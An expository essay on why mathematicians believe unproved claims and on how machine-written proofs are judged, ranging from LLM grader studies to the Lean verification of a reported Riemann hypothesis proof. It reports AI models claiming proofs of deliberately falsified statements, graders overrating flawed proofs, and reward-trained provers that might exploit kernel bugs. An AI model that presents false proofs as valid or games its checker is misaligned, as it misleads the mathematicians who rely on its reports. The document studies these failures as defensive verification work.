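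In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023), the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers explains why mathematicians generally believe that every digit appears equally often in π in the long run, although nobody had proved it when he wrote. He argues that there is no sign of any reason for some digits to be more common, and that without a reason an imbalance would be an outrageous coincidence. He proposes a general principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

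For example, e raised to the power π√163 has 18 digits before the decimal point and differs from a whole number by less than a trillionth. A deep theory in algebra explains this apparent coincidence. The absence of Goldbach pairs for 1,000,001 also has a reason, a very simple one. The weakness of the principle is that there may be a reason nobody has noticed. Nobody testing the bunkbed conjecture before 2024 had seen Hollom's arrangement of plates, so they had no sign of a reason for the conjecture to fail.

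### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematics. It requires a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that logically implies it. Every theorem must therefore have probability 1, even if nobody has proved it. Someone who is 95% sure of Goldbach's conjecture is either breaking the rules or admitting that the conjecture might not follow from the axioms.

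Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed a way round this in *Logical Induction* (2016). They imagine a market where a share in a mathematical statement pays 1 if the statement is true, so its price acts as a probability. Each day, a slow but reliable process proves more theorems, and the market sets new prices. The traders are all the programs that can decide quickly what to buy and sell. The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

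Suppose the market prices a long series of statements of the form "the digit of π in this position is 7" at 30 cents each, although only about a tenth of them turn out to be true. A simple program could keep selling shares and make money without limit. Prices that meet the criterion must therefore settle near 10 cents, unless some quick calculation can predict the digits better. Similarly, for any series of theorems that a program can list efficiently, the prices approach a dollar, often long before the slow process has proved the theorems.

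Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can produce such prices. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees concern only the long run, so the price of a particular conjecture may be badly wrong on any given day. If a general statement is true but has no proof from the axioms, its price stays below 1 forever, however many cases are confirmed. Gladkov and colleagues cite this work when they ask whether mathematicians could accept claims that are only highly probable, but the work does not provide a probability for any particular claim.

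### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, observe that many of the arguments mathematicians give for individual claims have just one step that is not deductively valid. The step is to treat two quantities as independent when nothing is known about how they are related, and so to multiply their averages. The first estimate of the Goldbach pairs used this step. Christiano and colleagues apply it to twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, and get an estimate of about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. Corrections like those of Hardy and Littlewood raise this estimate by about 30%.

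A heuristic estimate is uncertain in two ways. The actual number may differ from the estimate by chance, just as 100 coin tosses may not give exactly 50 heads. More seriously, someone may notice a connection that changes the whole estimate. For example, the heuristic argument that there are infinitely many twin primes works equally well for pairs of primes that differ by 1, until someone notices that one number in each pair is even. The argument gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many twin primes, but this accounts only for the uncertainty due to chance.

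The method applies well beyond pairs of primes. SHA-256 is a program that scrambles data into 256 bits. If its outputs for different 256-bit inputs behave independently, the probability that at least one input gives all zeros is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Christiano and colleagues sampled from a list of 105 pages about unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this type for more than 75% of the problems. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, because without a formal standard it is hard to know how often equally convincing arguments support false conclusions.

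Some researchers aim to define a heuristic estimator, which would do for heuristic arguments what a proof checker does for formal proofs. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and gives no result without one. A heuristic estimator would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and always return a best guess. Because another argument could change the guess, the estimator has to combine all the arguments it receives instead of stopping at the first valid one.

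A simple attempt shows why this is difficult. Suppose the estimator accepts proofs that a quantity lies between two limits and returns the midpoint of the tightest limits proved so far. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so the four must add up to 1. But the estimator gives each ½, which makes the total 2. Presuming that A and B are independent would give each ¼, which makes the total 1.

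Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. For instance, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, it should respect proofs, and irrelevant arguments should not affect it. They knew of no estimator with all six. They do not require every valid argument to improve the estimate, because accounting for one real correlation may make the estimate worse if it leaves out another that would cancel the first.

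*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If the arguments behind an estimate of 3,080 also implied that the true value was probably higher, the estimate should have been higher. The paper makes this principle precise in several ways but also finds obstacles to constructing an estimator whose errors average to zero, even for fairly simple problems.

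In 2025 Eric Neyman published a version of Gowers's principle that is precise enough to prove or disprove. It concerns randomly built circuits that scramble a string of 3n bits reversibly. About 2ⁿ of the inputs that end in n zeros should give outputs that also end in n zeros, and it would be an outrageous coincidence if none did. Neyman conjectures that every circuit with this property has a fairly short explanation that a fast program can check, and that the same program rejects every proposed explanation for at least 99% of random circuits. The explanation would only have to show that something about the circuit makes the coincidence much less surprising, not prove that it occurs.

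## Judging machine proofs written in ordinary language

A large language model can write a proof in ordinary mathematical prose within minutes. No kernel can check such a proof, so a person or another model has to judge whether it is correct. A correct final answer and expert-sounding writing are not good evidence that a machine's proof is correct, although readers in a hurry have long looked for both.

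### A right answer from a wrong argument

In graph theory, a tree is a network of points and lines in which exactly one route joins any two points. Suppose someone asks a model how many lines a tree with n points has, and it gives this solution:

> We use induction on n. A tree with one point has no lines. For larger n, every tree on the points 1 to n arises from a tree on the points 1 to n − 1 by adding the point n in one of two ways. Either we join n to one existing point, which adds a line, or we place n in the middle of an existing line, which replaces one line with two. Both increase the number of lines by one. So a tree with n points has n − 1 lines.

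The proof reaches the right answer and counts correctly in both operations, but its claim to cover every tree is false. After either operation, the point n has one or two lines, so neither operation can produce a tree in which n has three. The smallest such tree has four points, with 4 joined to 1, 2 and 3. A grader who tested the claim only on trees with up to three points would not find the error.

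The grader then has to decide how serious the mistake is. The whole induction rests on the false sentence, so the solution proves nothing about most large trees. But a reader can repair the proof by removing a point with only one line instead of the point n. Every tree with two or more points has such a point, because a walk that never turns back cannot revisit a point and must eventually stop. A strict grader would still deduct marks, since the solution lacks this idea.

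Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) quote the false step in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, among the errors they found in machine answers to research-level problems. The error matters more when counting the different trees on n numbered points. There are three trees on three points, and a fourth point can be added to each by joining it to one of the three points or by splitting one of the two lines, so the step gives 15 trees on four points. There are actually 16, as the step leaves out the tree with point 4 in the centre, joined to the other three.

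A final answer is usually one number or formula, and a model can reach it without a valid proof, by extending a pattern from small cases or by making two mistakes that cancel. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) note in *QED-Nano* that models trained mainly to get final answers right often reached them through shortcuts. And many theorems, such as the four colour theorem, have no final answer to check.

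Fluent writing used to be better evidence that a proof was correct, because someone who could set out a long argument in the right vocabulary, with the lemmas in a sensible order, had usually studied the subject for years. Language models write this way whether or not the argument works, and the mathematician Terence Tao says AI "has broken that signal". Son and colleagues report that Jang and Ryu, who used ChatGPT to help prove a result about optimisation, found that about 80% of its arguments were incorrect.

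Style can mislead model graders too. Son and colleagues gave graders correct solutions by experts, which were often terse, and solutions by machines. The model Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 46% of the experts' correct solutions above the average for their problem, compared with 53% of the wrong machine solutions.

### Scores on proof competitions

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is a high-school competition with six problems, each of which requires a proof. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov and colleagues tested models on that year's problems soon after the competition. The best model scored just under 5%, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a report on MathArena, a project that tests language models on new mathematics problems. A year later, GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 problems.

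The organisers of the Putnam competition for undergraduates graded machine solutions to their 2025 problems. DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale, running in a system designed to write proofs, scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human participants. The best models could therefore write correct proofs for hard problems by early 2026, at least when a proof was known to exist.

MathArena also tested how models respond when no proof exists. For its BrokenArXiv test, it took statements from the abstracts of recent research papers, made them false, for instance by reversing an implication, and asked models to prove them. A model passed if it identified the statement as false or reported that it had no proof, and failed if it claimed to have one.

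| Model | USAMO 2026 | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 solved almost every olympiad problem but also claimed to prove more than 60% of the false statements. A high competition score is therefore a poor guide to whether a model's proof of an uncertain claim, such as a researcher's new conjecture, is correct. The statements to prove in a competition are always true, so the score doesn't reflect a model's tendency to produce proofs of false ones.

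Another model marked the BrokenArXiv answers, and *Beyond Benchmarks* found its marking almost perfectly accurate. The task was easy because the model only had to check whether an answer claimed to prove the statement, not find the mistake.

### How a grader model works

A grader model receives the problem and a candidate solution. It often also receives a reference solution known to be correct and a rubric listing the points for each part of a proof. It looks for errors and gives a score from 0 to 7, the usual scale for olympiad problems.

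Qu and colleagues give an example rubric for a problem about a sequence of numbers. A solution earns 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that the sequence stays within fixed limits and 2 for showing that it eventually repeats. The rubric also lists a tempting claim that earns nothing without further argument, and a kind of incomplete solution that can earn at most 5. The model Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rubrics.

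QED-Nano is a small model trained to write olympiad proofs. During training, it wrote 16 solutions to each problem, a second model graded them, and solutions like the high-scoring ones became more likely. QED-Nano did better than some much larger models on two sets of proof problems. But if the grader regularly overlooks a kind of mistake, solutions containing it can also score highly, so training can make that mistake more common.

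A language model may score the same proof differently each time it grades it, because it generates its words partly at random. A common remedy is to grade each proof 16 times and take the most frequent score. This removes some of the randomness, but if the model misunderstands a step in the same way each time, most of the 16 scores will be wrong, and so will the final one.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested graders on 48 solutions with planted errors. They started with correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems, picked a target score at random for each, and introduced mistakes that would lower the score to that target. One problem is to prove that, for any fixed k, every digit of nᵏ in base 2n exceeds any chosen number once n is odd and large enough. For example, if n is 7 and k is 2, the base is 14, and 49 is 3 × 14 + 7, so the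 digits are 3 and 7. An error in setting up the base-2n digits also loses points for the later steps that depend on it.

Two experts graded every solution. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa weights a two-point difference four times as heavily as a one-point difference. The experts' kappa was 0.76.

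All 14 models tested on these solutions scored below 0.70, a common minimum for automated marking in education, even when given a reference solution and rubric. Without these, the best model scored 0.53. Some smaller models did worse with the extra material because they could not follow the reference solution. When models had the reference solution and rubric, taking the most frequent of 16 scores improved agreement by only about 5% over a single attempt.

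Ospanov and colleagues also proposed a method called MABGrader. The model first writes a defence of each possible score from 0 to 7. It then repeatedly picks one of these scores and rates how fair it is, favouring scores that have done well so far or that it has seldom tried. The idea is that judging whether a score is fair may be easier than coming up with it. The table compares MABGrader with taking the most frequent of 16 ordinary scores. Both methods use a reference solution and a rubric.

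| Grader | Agreement, ordinary scores | Average error, in points | Agreement, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | +1.38 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | +1.81 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | +2.15 | 0.35 |

Three of the four graders gave scores that were too high, by up to two points out of seven. MABGrader improved most of them considerably, but it needs a reference solution and a rubric, which a new theorem doesn't have.

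*Beyond Benchmarks* reaches a more favourable conclusion. MathArena had three models grade the USAMO 2026 solutions, combined their scores, and then had people review every solution. The reviewers seldom changed a score. The results for the individual graders were more mixed:

| Solutions by | After human review | Graded by GPT-5.4 | Graded by Claude Opus 4.6 | Graded by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
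| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.4% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

Gemini overrated its own solutions by 11 points and Claude's by 19. Missed errors would explain this more simply than favouritism, since Claude's solutions had more errors to miss. All three graders were accurate on GPT-5.4's solutions, but nearly all of these were correct, so a grader that gave every solution full marks would have been almost as accurate.

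The two studies are compatible. GPT-5.4 was a better grader than the other two models in MathArena's test, so the results depend a good deal on the choice of model. The people at MathArena also reviewed scores that models had already given, which may have influenced them, whereas the experts in the other study set the standard that the models had to match. Ospanov and colleagues planted subtle errors worth a few points each, which are harder to grade than a solution that is either complete or hopeless. A strong grader with a rubric can probably rank models in a competition, but it is less clear that it can find the single fatal step in a plausible proof.

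### Problems without a known solution

In February 2026, the First Proof challenge tested AI on ten research problems. The people who posed them had found solutions but not yet published them. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Scientific American reported mixed opinions of AI's overall performance. The mathematician Daniel Litt had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from publicly available models and thought ten would have been very surprising, while Kevin Barreto said that the models "seem to have struggled".

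Son and colleagues propose a way to compare several solutions when nobody knows which is right. They give a model each solution and ask it to solve a related problem whose answer they know. They repeat this many times and score the solution by how often the model succeeds. A correct solution should contain a method that helps with the related problem, while a wrong one should help less or even lead the model to a wrong answer. For example, a model that relied on the false step about trees would count 15 trees on four points instead of 16.

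The researchers collected 70 research-level problems and 122 variants from university mathematicians, who were paid about $600 for each problem with its variants and solutions. For each original problem, they chose nine machine solutions, four correct and five wrong, and added one by an expert. The model GPT-OSS-120B then ranked the solutions in two ways. When it graded them directly, its top-ranked solution was correct 67.2% of the time. When it used the related questions, the figure rose to 76.3%. Both methods had the same number of attempts, so the improvement did not come from extra computing.

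The new method was much less likely than direct grading to give a wrong solution a high score. Depending on the model, it scored only 8% to 14% of wrong solutions above the average for their problem. To find out why, Son and colleagues examined 112 wrong solutions that direct grading had rated above average and the new method below. Of these, 80 skipped steps that a reader would need, and 35 relied on a named result without deriving it or stating its conditions. This fits the idea that graders give too much credit to a confident summary.

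Direct grading did better on easier contest problems, where the solution it rated highest was correct 93.5% of the time, against 85.6% for the new method. A model that can solve the related question by itself will do so whichever solution it is given. The new method also depends on which related questions people choose. If every one asked how many lines a tree with a certain number of points has, the false step would always lead to the right answer and the solution would get full marks.

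Mathematicians do something similar when they try a new technique on other problems before trusting it. But a solution that helps with other problems may still contain an error, as Voevodsky's did. The method is therefore more useful for deciding which solutions an expert should read first than for accepting a proof.

### Comparing correct proofs

Two correct proofs can differ greatly in how much work they leave to the reader. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) compared the proofs that 13 models wrote for 382 competition problems. They measured how concise each proof was, how much calculation it needed and how difficult its ideas were. They also measured how varied each model's proofs were and whether the model could use a particular technique on request.

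To measure conciseness, they asked a model to shorten each proof as much as possible without changing the argument, and compared the lengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as the shortened versions. It often restated the goal and repeated the result before giving the final answer. Accuracy was only weakly related to these measures, except for the use of a requested technique, which counted only if the proof was correct.

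Asking models for shorter proofs made the proofs less reliable. A mild request for brevity lowered the typical model's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. A strong request lowered it by 10.9 points, and one model's by 31.7, because the models started leaving out important steps. A machine proof may therefore be short because it has a good idea or because it has a gap, and a grader cannot tell which without filling in the missing steps.

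Petrov and colleagues compared two proofs only if both had the right final answer and passed a check for completeness. When they dropped this requirement, the most accurate models fell in the ratings and several weaker ones rose. Wrong solutions were often simple, high-level arguments that looked elegant because they avoided the hard part of the problem.

### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many of them easy to state, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists them on a website. They have become a popular test for AI. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. The model had found solutions that already existed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Weil's post has since been deleted.

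Bloom listed the problems as open because he did not know of any solution. Finding the forgotten papers was useful, and the proofs in them may well have been correct. The mistake was about who had solved the problems, and checking the proofs line by line would not have revealed it.

Scientific American describes a less serious case, in which the key step in a result by Astra, a later OpenAI model, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI's first announcement seemed to overlook those papers. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". The earlier work made the proof less original than it had first appeared but did not affect its correctness.

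A proof can also be correct but answer the wrong question. In a 2026 case study on the Erdős problems, Google's researchers found that some answers were technically correct but missed what Erdős had meant. This could easily happen with one of his best-known questions. Every whole number leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2, 0 when divided by 3, 1 when divided by 4, 5 when divided by 6, or 7 when divided by 12. Erdős asked whether a finite list like this could cover every whole number using only odd divisors, all different. If the question is taken literally, the answer is yes, because every whole number leaves remainder 0 when divided by 1. He obviously meant divisors greater than 1, but if the problem statement leaves this out, that trivial one-line solution is correct.

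A grader who checks this answer only against the written problem will give it full marks. A very short solution to a problem that specialists have worked on for decades is a warning sign. The grader should then look up where the problem came from and ask whether the solution would have surprised the person who posed it.

OpenAI was more careful with its May 2026 disproof of Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. OpenAI says that outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining how it works and why it matters. That took several experts' time for a single result.

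### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. It grouped them into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

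The release included Lean proofs of about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers, and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

The next day it withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. A wrong sign can ruin a whole proof because it determines whether two terms cancel or add up, and the proof may need them to cancel. The error was in a highly technical part of geometry, where few people could have noticed it.

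Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited its own internal audit, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and the changes included repaired proofs, corrected claims and clearer assumptions, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

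Together, the withdrawals and revisions affected 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or about 2.4%. The overall error rate is unknown, because hardly anyone had had time to read the rest. At a week per manuscript, one expert would need about 14 years to read them all.

Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. He considered it more important than the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that the same model had produced a month earlier. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the proofs would have errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the results without a Lean proof.

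Opinions of the writing also varied. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the manuscripts as AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work. A mathematician who deletes badly written manuscripts from strangers will rarely miss anything important, but readers can no longer judge by style, because some of the AI manuscripts may contain correct proofs of results that specialists care about.

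Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof. He expected the community to take time to accept the results. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have started by announcing only the results that had Lean proofs, since so many mathematicians were sceptical of AI. This would have spared readers much of the work, and the company could have released the other results as it checked them.

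Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems the model had failed to solve, which would help readers judge the unchecked proofs. A model that tries 4,000 problems and produces 400 purported proofs, nearly all correct, deserves more trust than one that produces 3,000, from which the company picks the most convincing. OpenAI released statistics on the number of problems attempted but not the prompts it had used. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had generated some of the more specialised questions itself, and the company did not reply when Scientific American asked about this.

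The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a display of power rather than scholarship and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. An independent advisory group of mathematicians, which OpenAI had consulted beforehand, said the manuscripts included solutions to hundreds of open questions, but the group did not endorse them.

One of the manuscripts claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis implies this, so the formal proof of the hypothesis in November made the claim certain, even if the manuscript's argument is wrong. Anyone who wants to use that argument for something else still has to check it.

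## Machine proofs checked by computer

More than half of the main results in OpenAI's October release came as ordinary prose with no formal proof. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on 20 November 2026, was instead a formal proof with almost no prose. Nobody had read it from beginning to end, and Alpöge acknowledged that he did not fully understand some of the mathematics in it. The Lean and Mathlib communities still certified it within a day.

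### What Alpöge released

Alpöge published a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean code, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The code is split into 175,187 files averaging about 99 lines each, and it depends directly only on Mathlib.

Early news reports also mentioned a 250,000-page proof. Business Standard reports that Alpöge later said this figure was a joke and apologised for the confusion. He released only the code because he did not want to attach a sloppy write-up to such a famous problem and thought he could not produce a readable one. He agreed with critics that the code was "full of garbage" but pointed out that it compiles.

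He says that serious work began on 6 October and that the last step came on 16 November. By his account, he chose the general direction, and near the end Claude made advances well beyond what he could have done. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes the part of the note that describes the idea. The argument derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used for equations modulo a prime, where the corresponding Riemann hypothesis limits the number of solutions.

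Stepanov's method is to construct a polynomial that has every solution as a root many times, just as (x − 3)² has 3 as a root twice. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counting each root as many times as it repeats, so if a polynomial of degree 1,000 has each solution as a root ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions.

Mathematicians detect repeated roots with derivatives, but whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge writes that a chain of "theta lifts" takes the place of derivatives in his proof. A theta lift turns one highly symmetrical function into another with a different kind of symmetry. Claude suggested using a chain of √X lifts to study the primes up to X, or 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million. Specialists can see from this description where the argument comes from, but the description is far too brief for them to check the proof.

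The release has five main theorems, which go beyond the original hypothesis. Some concern Dirichlet L-functions, which are sums like the zeta function but with terms weighted in a repeating pattern. For example, the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0 gives 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ and so on, which mathematicians use to compare the number of primes in the sequence 1, 5, 9, 13, … with the number in 3, 7, 11, 15, …. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) explains that the theorems cover every Dirichlet L-function but not wider classes of functions.

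### Compiling the code and listing its axioms

On 12 November, eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean". Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists them. Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean? The joint statement of the Lean and Mathlib communities covered the same four points.

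When Lean compiles the code, its kernel checks every inference. Lean reports an error if an inference does not follow, a file is missing or a proof cites a lemma that does not exist. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, according to the log that Andrew Sutherland kept at MIT.

TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports that dozens of people also built the library themselves and obtained the same proof file. One rebuild used a machine with no network connection. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* states that the result matched byte for byte, over more than 61.5 billion bytes. The proof therefore does not depend on anything peculiar to Alpöge's computer or on anything the code might have downloaded while compiling.

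Code can compile without proving anything, however. Lean users write `sorry` in place of a proof they have not finished, and Lean then gives a warning but no error. An author can also declare any statement to be an axiom. The following two lines compile:

```
axiom key_step : RiemannHypothesis
theorem main : RiemannHypothesis := key_step
```

A reader could easily miss one `sorry` in 17 million lines, but Lean can trace a theorem back through every result it depends on and list the axioms used. Any `sorry` appears in that list as an extra axiom. Sutherland found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

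The first standard axiom makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets users treat related objects as one, as people do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. The third is a form of the axiom of choice, which provides an object from any collection known to be non-empty. Mathlib relies on these axioms throughout, so a mathematician who objected to them would also have to object to much of modern mathematics.

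The list of axioms doesn't show assumptions written into the theorem itself, because proving "if A, then B" does not require A as an axiom. Duran (2025), in *RH demo*, published Lean code that derives the Riemann hypothesis from a package of assumptions in analysis, which still needed independent checking. Duran labelled the result as conditional, but someone less honest could have given the theorem a misleading name, and the list might still have looked normal. To find such an assumption, someone has to read the theorem's statement.

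### Whether the statement is the Riemann hypothesis

In *MENTA v6*, posted on a Lean forum in May 2025, González (2025) announced a full formalisation of a condition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, with no use of `sorry`. Five minutes later, another user pointed to a comment in the code that described its zeta function as a stub, a stand-in for a definition not yet written. Even if the kernel accepted the proof, the theorem was therefore about the stub and not the actual zeta function.

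The author of that code had at least labelled the stub. A bad definition can be much harder to notice. The following Lean-style statement may look right to someone who remembers that ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …:

```
def IsZetaZero (s : ℂ) : Prop :=
  HasSum (fun n : ℕ => 1 / (n + 1 : ℂ) ^ s) 0

theorem riemann (s : ℂ) (h : IsZetaZero s) : s.re = 1 / 2
```

Under this definition, a complex number s is a zero if the terms 1, 1/2ˢ, 1/3ˢ and so on add up to 0. The theorem states that the real part of every such s is ½. But the terms have a sum only when the real part of s is greater than 1, and a short argument that goes back to Euler shows that the sum is never 0 there. So the theorem is true only because no number counts as a zero. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeros of a function that extends this sum to other values of s, and the definition leaves out that extension. A careful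 reader might have suspected a problem because the theorem makes no exception for the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

A small change makes the statement false instead. Mathlib has another notation for infinite sums, which gives the value 0 when there is no sum, so that users don't have to prove a sum exists every time they write one. If we defined ζ(s) with that notation, every number with real part between 0 and 1 would count as a zero, including ¼, whose real part is not ½.

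Alpöge avoided this danger by using a definition that was already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that formalised the theory of these functions and stated the hypothesis formally. In words, the statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. The statement has to exclude 1 because the zeta function is infinite there, while Lean requires a function to have an ordinary value everywhere.

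Mathlib's definition of the zeta function is technical, but readers do not have to take it on trust. The library also contains proofs that the function equals the infinite sum wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. A standard theorem of complex analysis implies that these two properties determine the function everywhere except at 1. Sutherland also checked whether the new proof could be used to derive other statements equivalent to the hypothesis. If the definition had been wrong, at least one of those derivations would probably have failed.

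An author could still have changed the meaning of a familiar name or symbol somewhere in the 17 million lines, so that the last line only appears to be Mathlib's statement. Comparison tools rule this out. The user of one such tool, Comparator, writes a short challenge file that states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The person claiming the proof supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. Comparator then checks that the two statements match and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.

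The check is only as reliable as the challenge file. According to Lean's documentation, Comparator's check assumes that the user controls or trusts this file and everything it imports, and has not already compiled the solution, because hostile code in it could have altered the challenge. Two independent comparison tools confirmed that all five of Alpöge's main theorems matched their intended statements.

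Lean users had wanted an official tool of this kind for some time. Rute (2025) asked for one in May 2025, noting that the two existing tools lacked official support and might depend on faulty components. Buzzard (2025) wrote that he had always resisted trusting AI to formalise definitions. In this case, people had written the definition before the proof existed, so nobody had to trust AI with it.

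While the checks were still going on, James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said he was 98 or 99% confident (quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*). His one caution was that you have to make sure a Lean verification proves what you want it to prove.

### Kernel bugs and independent kernels

A bug in a kernel could cause it to accept a false proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* acknowledges that Lean has had bugs, like any other software. A well-known case occurred in Coq, the proof assistant Gonthier used to formalise the four colour theorem.

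Coq's kernel uses a fast evaluator to do calculations inside proofs. For several years, the evaluator treated some of the options as identical in any definition that listed more than 256 of them. Coq could therefore accept a proof that two different options were the same. It could also prove that they were different, and from that contradiction a user could prove anything. The developers fixed the bug in the mid-2010s. Hardly anyone writes a definition with more than 256 options, which helps explain why the bug lasted so long.

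A bug like this is a greater worry with a machine's proof than with a person's. Seventeen million lines have far more chances to trigger a rare fault than the few thousand lines of a typical human project. Developers may also have trained the model by rewarding it when Lean accepted its proofs, in which case a proof that exploited a bug would have received the same reward as a valid one.

Independent kernels are the main defence. Lean's rules are public, so anyone can write another program that applies them. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that runs such programs on a shared set of tests, includes kernels written in C++, Rust, Haskell, C# and even TeX, the language mathematicians use to typeset papers. A presentation by Lean (2026) points out that disagreements between two kernels expose bugs that neither would have caught alone.

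The other kernels worked from an export, a plain list of definitions, statements and elementary proof steps, instead of Alpöge's source files. The checkers chose this because Lean is a general-purpose programming language, and code can run while a file is being compiled. *Verifying leangoppa* (2023), a cr.yp.to guide to checking an unrelated Lean proof, warns that malicious code anywhere in the software or the proof can spoil the verification, for example by changing the file that records the result. A kernel reads the export as data and never runs it.

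Sutherland's log gave these results as of 22 November:

| Checker | Written in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | Accepted every module; check of the full export still running |
| nanoda | Rust | Accepted the full export in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| con-leche | Lean | Accepted the full export in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| lean4lean | Lean | Accepted every module |

Five of the modules at first failed because they reached lean4lean's limit on the number of steps, not because lean4lean found an invalid inference. They passed when Sutherland raised the limit.

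Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo carried out a separate review. IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo* reports that he recompiled all the modules, checked which axioms the theorems depended on and ran nanoda, which accepted 1,484,729 declarations (individual definitions, axioms or theorems) without finding an error.

All these kernels apply the same rules, so they would all accept a false proof if the rules themselves allowed a contradiction. According to the joint statement reported by Mint (2026), two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, address this with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Such a guarantee cannot be absolute, because by Gödel's theorem it has to rest on stronger assumptions than the proofs it covers, and a program has to check the guarantee too. But a false theorem would now have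 to get past several programs written by different people and a formal argument that one of them is sound.

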